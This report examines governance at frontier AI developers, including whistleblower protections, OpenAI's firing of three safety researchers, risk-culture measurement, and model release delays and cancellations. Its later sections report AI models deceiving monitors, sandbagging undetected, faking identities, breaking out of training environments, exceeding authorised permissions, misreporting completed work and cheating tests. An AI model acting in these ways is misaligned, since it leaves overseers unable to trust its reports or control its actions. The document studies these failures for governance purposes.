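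Whistleblowers who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances. According to the summary in OpenAI's policy for its EU staff, they are protected if the company or an authority failed to act in time on an earlier report, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This is close to the last resort proposed in the 2024 letter.

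The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can reply with questions through the encrypted system. For about the first eight months, the directive did not yet cover reports about the AI Act.

The directive protects people who report breaches but not those who simply disagree with a decision. That distinction is less clear under the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could argue that a careless judgement breached this duty. The geographical limit may matter more, because a researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report but probably can't rely on European law if a US employer dismisses them for it.

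### Federal bills

US federal law protects whistleblowers who report on particular subjects, such as securities fraud, but not on AI safety in general. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to their company or the government, and would prevent companies from making them sign away these rights. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

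Another federal proposal could weaken California's protection indirectly. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a leaked draft bill that he says Anthropic had circulated. He says it would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. Even if SB 53's ban on retaliation survived such a law, employees would have fewer violations to report and would have to rely more on showing a specific and substantial danger.

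### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for raising concerns and working with outsiders. The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of both sides in a report that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

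The background was a disagreement about whether people will still be able to follow AI models' reasoning. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's staff used this written reasoning to investigate the intrusion at Hugging Face. During the summer, some AI researchers began to worry about new designs that would reason for longer but write less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs.

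Balesni shared a link to Greenblatt's draft in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a senior executive and a board member. He seems to have used the internal routes available to him, but no law or company rule entitled him to a formal answer.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source and asked for the researchers' Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all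 three.

The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes OpenAI's first public statement, which said its investigation had confirmed that the three staffers it fired mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI later said it had not fired them for speaking out. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not publicly described the information.

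The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion and had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak wrote that managers told him they were firing him for how he communicated with METR, without giving details, although "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

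Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear.

Some facts favour OpenAI's account. Its Raising Concerns Policy already listed using "non-approved communication channels" and disclosing information to third parties without authorisation as examples of misconduct. All three had criticised the pace of AI development in public for weeks without losing their jobs. On 11 September, Korbak posted that he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. The company also had reason to fear insiders. On 13 October, US prosecutors announced charges against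 one of its engineers for hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room.

Other facts favour the researchers. Using disappearing messages cannot prove a leak, and Korbak says that many people in Silicon Valley use them as a basic security practice. He had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Dismissing three outspoken safety researchers at once, without written reasons, was bound to alarm their colleagues, even if OpenAI had good evidence that it could not publish.

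SB 53's whistleblower protections may well cover the researchers because of the work they did. Their warnings to superiors could be protected if they concerned a specific and substantial danger. Their conversations with METR or Greenblatt would not be protected, because neither is a public authority. If the researchers sued, a court could find that OpenAI fired them for those conversations and still find no violation of the law.

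On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI, urging it to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and others. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

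Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. That did not happen, and METR was one of the four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. But TheZvi reports that former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The letter set a deadline of 13 November, but no reply from OpenAI has become public.

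## What is a healthy risk culture, and can it be measured?

Risk culture is the set of shared habits that determine how staff notice, discuss and act on risk. Korbak's remark that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns describes OpenAI's risk culture. Outsiders can read a company's reporting policy, but they have to infer its habits from what people do and are willing to say.

### From accident inquiries to bank supervision

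Accident investigators often look for causes in an organisation as well as its machinery, as the Columbia space shuttle board did when it blamed NASA's culture. Safety specialists call an organisation's habits around danger its "safety culture". They call the part a questionnaire can measure its "safety climate", meaning what staff currently believe about how seriously their managers take safety.

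Bank regulators took up a similar idea after the 2008 crisis. In April 2014 the Financial Stability Board (2014), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published guidance to help supervisors assess a bank's risk culture. The Board said that weaknesses in risk culture "were a root cause" of the crisis. Five months earlier, in the consultation draft, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), it had said more cautiously that such failures were "often considered" a root cause. The draft's wording is easier to defend, since Ellul and Yerramilli linked stronger risk functions to lower risk at US banks, but their index measured risk officers and board committees, not the habits of staff.

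The draft takes its definition from a 2009 banking industry report, which describes risk culture as the norms that determine an organisation's collective ability to identify, understand, openly discuss and act on risk. Because this ability is collective, a bank can have a poor risk culture even when every trader privately sees the danger, if nobody mentions it in a meeting.

The draft groups the signs of a sound culture under four headings. "Tone from the top" is about whether leaders behave as they tell others to. "Accountability" means staff know they will answer for the risks they take. "Effective challenge", which the final guidance widened to communication and challenge, means people can question a decision before it is final. "Incentives" covers pay and promotion. The Code's seven indicators of a healthy risk culture fall mostly under tone, challenge and incentives, and a separate measure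 on responsibilities covers accountability.

Some of the draft's more specific tests have no counterpart in the Code. Under the draft, supervisors should check whether a bank has ways to limit the influence of dominant personalities, whether its unusually profitable units face real challenge, and how quickly managers fix problems that internal auditors raise. All three tests would also suit an AI company whose founder still runs it.

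The board refused to define a "good" or "bad" culture. It told supervisors to look for the habits behind repeated problems, and to gather evidence from all their work so that banks would not treat the assessment as form-filling. Some authorities had consulted or hired behavioural psychologists. Assessing culture this way depends on close, continuing access to a bank's staff and records. METR's employees at Anthropic have something like that access, but the AI Office mostly has to ask for documents.

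### Seven indicators, on paper and in practice

The Code's first indicator is leadership. Good evidence of this would be a chief executive delaying a launch on the advice of safety staff and explaining to everyone what the company lost by waiting. Recording a video about the safety framework could nominally meet the indicator, but it would be weaker evidence. The Financial Stability Board also wanted supervisors to look at the tone "in the middle". At an AI developer, that would include the tone set by the team leader who decides whether an evaluator gets two more days to test a model.

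The best evidence of open communication and challenge is a file of objections with written answers, including some objections that changed the decision. An invitation to comment on a risk assessment is weaker evidence, because a company could send it the afternoon before signing the document. An empty file may mean that staff agreed or that they had given up objecting. Meta's statement that its review of Muse Spark ended in "alignment" fits either explanation.

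An auditor could check a company's incentives by looking at its bonus rules and promotion records, including whether people who delayed a launch advanced as quickly as those who met the date. A company could add a line about responsibility to its appraisal form while paying everyone partly in shares whose value depends on the next release. Safety staff paid in those shares would have the same financial interest in the launch as the people they check.

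The fourth indicator, anonymous surveys, measures whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's framework. Training can quickly improve the last two without affecting the first, so a company that reports one average for all three could show progress after an hour-long online course.

Staff should use the reporting channels, and the company should act on what it learns. The number of reports alone is a poor measure, because a company with no reports may have no problems or may have staff who don't trust it, and a company that wants a high number can encourage trivial ones. It would be more useful to know how long each case took and what changed as a result. Reports of near misses, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not, are especially valuable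 because near misses should be much more common than accidents. A company where staff report many near misses and see the underlying problems fixed probably has a healthier risk culture than one where staff report none.

The annual reminder about the whistleblower policy is the easiest indicator to verify but the least informative, because a company can meet it by sending one email. To find out whether staff absorbed the reminder, the company could ask a random sample whom they would contact about a suspicious test result.

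The last indicator, no retaliation, covers negative evaluations and a hostile work environment as well as dismissal and legal action. But it concerns people who give information to "competent authorities", so a company could probably meet it while punishing someone for talking to an outside evaluator, which is what the three researchers say OpenAI did. A company can also investigate itself and declare that it found no retaliation. A stronger check would follow people who raised concerns for two years and compare their ratings, pay and departures with those of colleagues in similar jobs. An outside auditor would have to do this, since many of them should be anonymous to the company.

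Other industries also find culture hard to measure. In *Risk culture survey*, Risk.net and the advisory firm Catalyst questioned more than 130 risk managers. While 87% thought risk culture was key to understanding risk, only 27% thought their own employer measured it well. Almost three-quarters said the risk function was accountable for risk culture, and 28% said the business lines and other corporate functions were. If an AI developer makes its chief risk officer responsible for culture, the head of research, whose team takes most of the risks, may treat it as somebody else's job.

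### Do staff surveys predict accidents?

Many health services treat safety culture as an early warning of harm. Safer Care Victoria's *Victorian Safety Culture Guide* (2025), written for hospital boards and executives in the Australian state, recommends measuring it for that reason and calls it a reliable predictor. But a predictor that is reliable on average can still miss a particular disaster.

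For example, Spill's *Why staff surveys and organisational metrics can give leaders false comfort* describes Odessa S. Hamilton's argument about a global financial group. One of the group's trading divisions consistently scored above the group average in staff surveys, with completion rates often over 70%. After misconduct came to light, internal reviews found that several staff had expressed concerns but assumed that few colleagues shared them, and nobody wanted to look disloyal. This single case can't show how often surveys fail, but it shows that a high score and a good response rate can coexist with serious misconduct.

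Nobody can yet convincingly test whether risk culture survey scores predict incidents at AI developers. The simplest design would survey staff first and count incidents over the following year, since a survey taken after an accident may only reflect the accident's effect on morale. But there are very few frontier developers. If twelve took part, the correlation between scores and incidents (0 if they are unrelated, 1 or −1 if they move together perfectly) would have to be stronger than about 0.58 for a standard statistical test to distinguish it from chance. Comparing fifty teams inside one company would lower that threshold to about 0.28, but those teams would share the same leaders.

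Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because teams that feel safe reporting problems will report more of them, so the healthiest team may appear to have the worst record. Researchers would need a count that does not depend on staff choosing to report, such as the number of automatic alerts triggered when a model tries to leave its test environment.

Outsiders could at least follow the scores over time if companies published them, as Britain's National Health Service does. *We are not getting safer* (2024) used the NHS staff survey to show that the share of staff who felt secure raising concerns about clinical safety had fallen to a five-year low. Over 40% could not say with confidence that their organisation treated staff fairly after an error or near miss. Ambulance services did particularly badly. The survey also covers working conditions. According to Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture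 in the NHS*, only 47% of staff in 2024 said they could meet the conflicting demands on their time. An evaluator testing a model two weeks before launch might well have the same difficulty.

No frontier developer appears to publish anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight developers' policies with the Code and listed no survey of safety culture at any of them. The closest was xAI's intention to publish an employee survey about important future developments in AI, which seems to be about where the technology is heading rather than whether staff feel able to object. Developers may survey their safety culture privately, and the Code does not oblige them to publish the results. Confidentiality alone doesn't explain the absence, since Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report drew on a staff survey about how much AI was speeding up research.

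### A rising score in a worsening company

Even if staff answer a survey honestly, the results can mislead when the workforce changes. For example, a developer might have 200 staff, of whom 120 are comfortable raising concerns and 80 are not. Over the next year, it dismisses a well-known critic, 40 of the uncomfortable staff leave, and 30 of the comfortable staff lose their confidence. The company hires 40 replacements, who say they would be happy to raise concerns but have never tried to do so there. The share of staff who say they are comfortable rises from 60% to 65%, even though 30 people have lost confidence.

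In both years, 80% of the comfortable staff fill in the survey. The response rate among uncomfortable staff falls from 70% in the first year to 40% in the second, because more of them doubt that the survey is anonymous.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Staff comfortable raising concerns | 120 | 130 |
| Staff not comfortable | 80 | 70 |
| Comfortable staff who respond | 96 | 104 |
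| Uncomfortable staff who respond | 56 | 28 |
| Published comfort score | 96 ÷ 152 = 63% | 104 ÷ 132 = 79% |

The score rises by 16 points. But among the 160 people who worked there throughout, the number who were comfortable fell from 120 (75%) to 90 (56%). Even a survey that everyone answered would have shown a small improvement, from 60% to 65%, because new staff replaced unhappy ones.

The company could have caught this by publishing the response rate, which fell from 76% to 66%, asking people who leave the same question, or having an outside firm track the same individuals from year to year while keeping their names from the company. Readers can make a rough correction by assuming the worst and then the best about everyone who did not answer. In the second survey, that puts the true figure anywhere between 52% and 86%, so the headline figure of 79% is far more precise than the survey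 data support.

Survey answers are harder to report for small teams. If only five people test models for biological risks, publishing their answers separately might identify them, but including them only in the company average would hide the answers of the group whose comfort matters most.

### Robinson, Coxon and the argument about trial and error

No surveys of culture at these companies have been published, so most public evidence comes from individuals. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic in early October 2026 titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen those reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

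He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. As NDTV Profit summarises the argument, this method allows failures by design, and each failure could do more damage as models become more capable. The risk also accumulates across launches. If each launch had a hypothetical 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 12 launches would be about 22%. A company can accept that risk if the worst outcome is an embarrassing chatbot, but not if it is a pandemic.

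The case for iterative deployment is that real users find problems that laboratory tests didn't anticipate, and a company that waits for complete proof of safety may wait forever. Robinson answered that researchers should develop new ways of ensuring that models "make safe choices when we aren't looking" before anyone built significantly more capable ones, according to Mint, which quotes his essay at length. He blamed OpenAI's culture for the failure to wait, saying that its approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

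OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when needed. It said it was also expanding its work with outside evaluators and its monitoring of models during training. Its slowdown of work on Astra in August supports the claim that it holds back when needed. But the slowdown came weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face, so it also fits Robinson's description of a company that tightens its safeguards after a failure. A willingness to pause once a problem is visible also does not address his concern about problems nobody has seen.

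Robinson's evidence is strongest on the care that went into tests and reports before each launch, because he worked on them directly. He had helped to build the process he was criticising, which makes his account more credible. He was in a weaker position to know the motives of the executives above him.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. In his resignation statement, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

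Anthropic could do well on most of the Code's indicators and still fit Coxon's description of it. Its staff could understand the risks, discuss them freely and feel comfortable raising them, and the company could carry on regardless. The banking definition covers this case better because it includes acting on risk as well as discussing it.

He also alleged that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they softened for the press. That would be a failure of tone from the top. But Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, responded by publicly agreeing that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, and that the risk from present models was low. Anthropic tolerates some open disagreement, at least from senior people, since Hubinger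 could post this and keep his job.

Coxon agreed that current models could not cause extinction. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as saying that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". People who believe that might take extra care, or they might decide to do without ordinary caution. He objected to where the companies were heading, which a committee that reviews one model at a time may never discuss.

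### Axios's two dozen sources

On 24 November the news site Axios reported on internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with them. Both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and some staff thought these models were too dangerous to release. According to Daily Sabah, one technical worry was that training by reward can teach a model to cheat on its tests. The other was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

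Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Several said their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks are, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a blog post hostile to both companies that relays parts of the Axios report.

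OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself. It had also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. As the Hugging Face intrusion demonstrated, Anthropic's first point is a fair reply to staff who wanted to restrict powerful models to internal use, but it does not answer those who wanted to stop training. Axios's report included no response from executives to the charge about profits, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

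The charge that executives were out of touch is harder to reconcile with their public statements. Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in an essay for common limits across the industry, and Sam Altman had praised it. Dario Amodei had written in September that developers must improve their models more slowly, and he announced Anthropic's pause in general releases six days after the report. Staff may reasonably doubt that executives will act on such statements under commercial pressure, but that is a complaint more about what executives will do than about what they understand.

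### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign or talk to reporters are not a random sample of staff. Two dozen sources at companies with thousands of employees might speak for a small minority or for most of their colleagues. Reporters also look for people with something alarming to say, and a person who has just given up a well-paid job has a motive to believe that leaving was necessary.

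The bias also runs the other way, because staff who stay may hold shares, fear dismissal or believe they can do more good from inside, and any of these can keep a worried person quiet. In 2024 Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were highly sought after, although a minority objected. But several safety researchers had just left, and the remaining staff seem more content partly because of such departures, as in the invented survey. Some people also leave for reasons other than protest. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* reported that Brundage, a senior policy researcher who left that year, wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and there was little sign of ill feeling.

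Testimony is therefore better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is. A former employee's account can establish that the person who oversaw 12 safety reports thought the company careless, and the silence of hundreds of colleagues does not prove him wrong. Testimony is most useful when it leads to something checkable, such as the number of days between the last test result and each launch.

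An outside assessor could do better than reporters or a voluntary survey by interviewing randomly chosen staff. If 60 people answered frankly, the result would normally fall within about 13 percentage points of the true company-wide figure. METR's employees at Anthropic already have the access to do this. Apollo Research would find it harder at OpenAI under its publication terms.

### Would people from other industries change the culture?

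Robinson also proposed that AI companies rely more on the safety expertise of other fields and adopt safeguards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power. The Financial Stability Board had made a similar suggestion to banks in 2013, that non-executive directors from healthcare or nuclear energy could bring a fresh perspective on risk. Finance is another obvious source of expertise for AI developers, since banks employ many people whose job is to question profitable activities.

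Such recruits would bring working habits that AI companies could use immediately, such as reporting near misses, recording dissent and stopping work when an alarm sounds, but they would know less about the models. One criticism of the three lines model in banking was that risk specialists lacked the knowledge to challenge the people they monitored, and a nuclear engineer facing a research team might have the same problem. The recruits' industries also know their hazards well partly because of past accidents. NASA, for example, adopted its dissent procedure only after losing Columbia and its crew. Borrowing the expertise Robinson wants would help AI companies avoid some of the same errors, but not errors that only AI can produce.

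The banking studies suggest that a recruit's standing matters as much as their experience. A former airline safety chief who reports to the head of research and learns the launch date from a company-wide email will probably change little. One who reports to the board and can see the original test records would have a better chance of changing things, especially if the first launch they questioned was delayed and all staff knew why.

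## When has internal governance delayed or stopped a model?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models since 2025, usually giving safety as the reason. A delay alone is weak evidence about internal governance, because companies also delay launches when a product is unfinished or a scandal makes the timing awkward. Governance deserves credit for a delay only if the model would otherwise have been released sooner.

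### A test for crediting governance

A case is good evidence that internal governance works if it meets four conditions:

- The company had planned a release or a training run.
- An identified person or body objected, under a rule that entitled them to do so.
- The company changed its plan.
- Other explanations, such as a recent accident, public pressure or a poor product, are weaker.

Suppose that in the imaginary launch, the chief risk officer had warned that the 47% score was too low, the risk committee had ordered three more weeks of testing, and the launch had slipped by three weeks. That would count as internal governance delaying a model. If a rival's model had caused a disaster in the same week, the chief executive might have waited anyway, and it would be unclear whether the committee had caused the delay.

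Many cases fail the test because no one is identified as having objected. A chief executive's decision to wait may be wise, but it doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive wanted to go ahead and someone else objected. This condition is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because companies announce what "we" decided and seldom publish the advice behind it. A case can therefore fail simply because the evidence is missing.

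### The two delays Zico Kolter described

The best evidence that a body inside OpenAI has delayed a release comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Sam Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. Kolter, who chairs the committee that can halt releases, was a witness.

In November 2025 he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, according to Fortune (2025). On 12 May 2026 he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

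These delays meet the first three conditions fairly well. The company had models to release, a committee with the power to halt them asked for more time, and Kolter said the company did not push back. The requests also came before the Hugging Face intrusion and the public alarm that followed, so neither can explain them.

But no public account gives the models' names, the dates, the reasons, the length of the delays or their cost. A two-day wait for a missing report and a two-month wait for a new safeguard would both fit the testimony. The models might also have been late for other reasons. OpenAI stood to benefit from the testimony, since it was defending itself against the charge that its nonprofit no longer mattered. Kolter was under oath and is not an OpenAI employee, so he probably didn't invent the requests, but he could have overstated their importance.

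The informal delays may reveal more than the formal ones, since they suggest that a launch can wait until the committee gets an answer. But they could also reflect slow paperwork, because a late answer delays a launch whether or not the question was a good one.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Later that year, OpenAI held back several pieces of work in quick succession.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
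|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face intrusion, paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a continuing hold on its largest planned run |
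| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause was mainly a response to the intrusion. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its research systems. The slowdown seems to have begun before OpenAI reached its finding about Astra. Earlier in the week of 7 August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI would have had reason to stop even without a safety framework, because its models had gained administrator access to some of its internal systems.

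The restrictions on Astra, which had played no part in the intrusion, are better evidence for the framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of evaluations, followed by expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level. The next day it announced this and a pause on Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls. Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown. A written rule and a test result therefore changed what staff could do with a model. But OpenAI had just accidentally broken into another firm's systems, so it was likely to read a borderline result more cautiously than usual.

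Again, no public information shows who recommended the restrictions or whether anyone argued against them. OpenAI's four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, Kolter's committee or any executive's decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release, which suggests that the government did not order the delay.

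Astra came out 27 days after the August finding. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how late that was. The hold on the largest run lasted longer than the two-week pause, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments. It gave no figure for the cost of the new security measures except its 20% estimate for monitoring.

There was probably a competitive disadvantage as well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for such a pause because it believed its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. Axios also noted that neither company was actually stopping.

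The delay left Astra much better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. In a simulated hacking test, OpenAI also tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI credited much of the improvement in Astra's behaviour to "several long-running alignment workstreams", so the delay itself may have contributed little to it. One gain that could outlast the pause is a testing requirement. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra and similar models must now pass alignment tests before anyone uses them internally.

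OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection. This matters for governance because the company's thresholds depend on test results. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released such a model only weeks after its agents had hacked other firms. OpenAI partly addresses the point in the safety overview it published with the release. It stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

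According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret. OpenAI's own earlier simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks was more reassuring, with Astra receiving about half as many serious warnings as Sol. Both results can be right, since a model may behave well in ordinary work and badly in a test built around hacking. A release decision can therefore depend heavily on which tests the decision-maker sees.

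### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. The launch had been planned for October and was days or weeks away, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work.

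Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in testing, the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission and used external tools when it was unsafe to do so. It also misreported what it had and hadn't done. It did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, although it was better at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help.

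Jain described this as a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model to persist when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 was less "lazy" than earlier models. But a model that has learned to push past obstacles may do the same with ones people put there on purpose.

This is the clearest case of a planned release that did not happen, and the company attributed this to test results. It is much less clear who made the decision. Jain explained the reasons, but she could have made the decision, recommended it or simply spoken for the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designate decides, but no published account confirms that either did so in this case.

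It is also hard to tell which rule OpenAI applied. OpenAI has not published the model's scores or the standard it missed, and the framework's thresholds concern severe harm, not whether a model describes its work honestly. The framework may still have applied. OpenAI had written on 1 September that a model with Astra's hacking ability needs a very high standard of alignment, because it could cause severe harm by acting without authorisation. If GPT-6.1 was as good at hacking as its predecessor, worse alignment would count against it under the framework. OpenAI has not given this as its reason.

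Several other explanations are plausible:

- **A recent incident.** On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train offline, exploited a network flaw and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions a few weeks later would have looked reckless.
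- **Public pressure.** Jacob Coxon had warned earlier that month that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Altman had endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Executives from OpenAI and other companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.
- **Product quality.** Customers don't want a model that misreports its own work, so a company with no safety process might have held it back too.
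- **Publicity.** Sceptics could suspect OpenAI of cancelling the launch to make its technology look powerful. Jackson expected this claim and doubted it, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

Product quality is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because the test failures were both a safety problem and a product defect. The incident and the public pressure probably made the decision easier, but they don't explain why OpenAI singled out this model when it had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

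The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has often presented new models, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But more models were due soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept most of its investment.

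The 20 September incident is also an early test of OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breakouts. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Either the alert was not serious enough to trigger the rule, or staff took much longer than the rule allows.

### Anthropic's safeguards, restrictions and delays

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had, including better protection of the weights and filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, though it had not established this. OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra more than a year later.

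Anthropic's safety framework changed the conditions of this release, but Anthropic did not report any delay. The case is a useful example of a company acting on uncertain evidence under its own rule, but not of anyone stopping a launch. The precaution was also incomplete because there was an eleven-month gap in filtering contractors' conversations.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for hacking, from the general public and gave access only to selected organisations. It released a safer version about two months later. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. No known objection led to either step, and the public accounts do not identify a rule that required them. An attack by a customer using Mythos would also have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and new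 regulation, so ordinary commercial caution might have produced the same decision.

In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and a companion model offline under an emergency export control directive, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This restriction was much stronger than Anthropic's own, and it did not result from internal governance.

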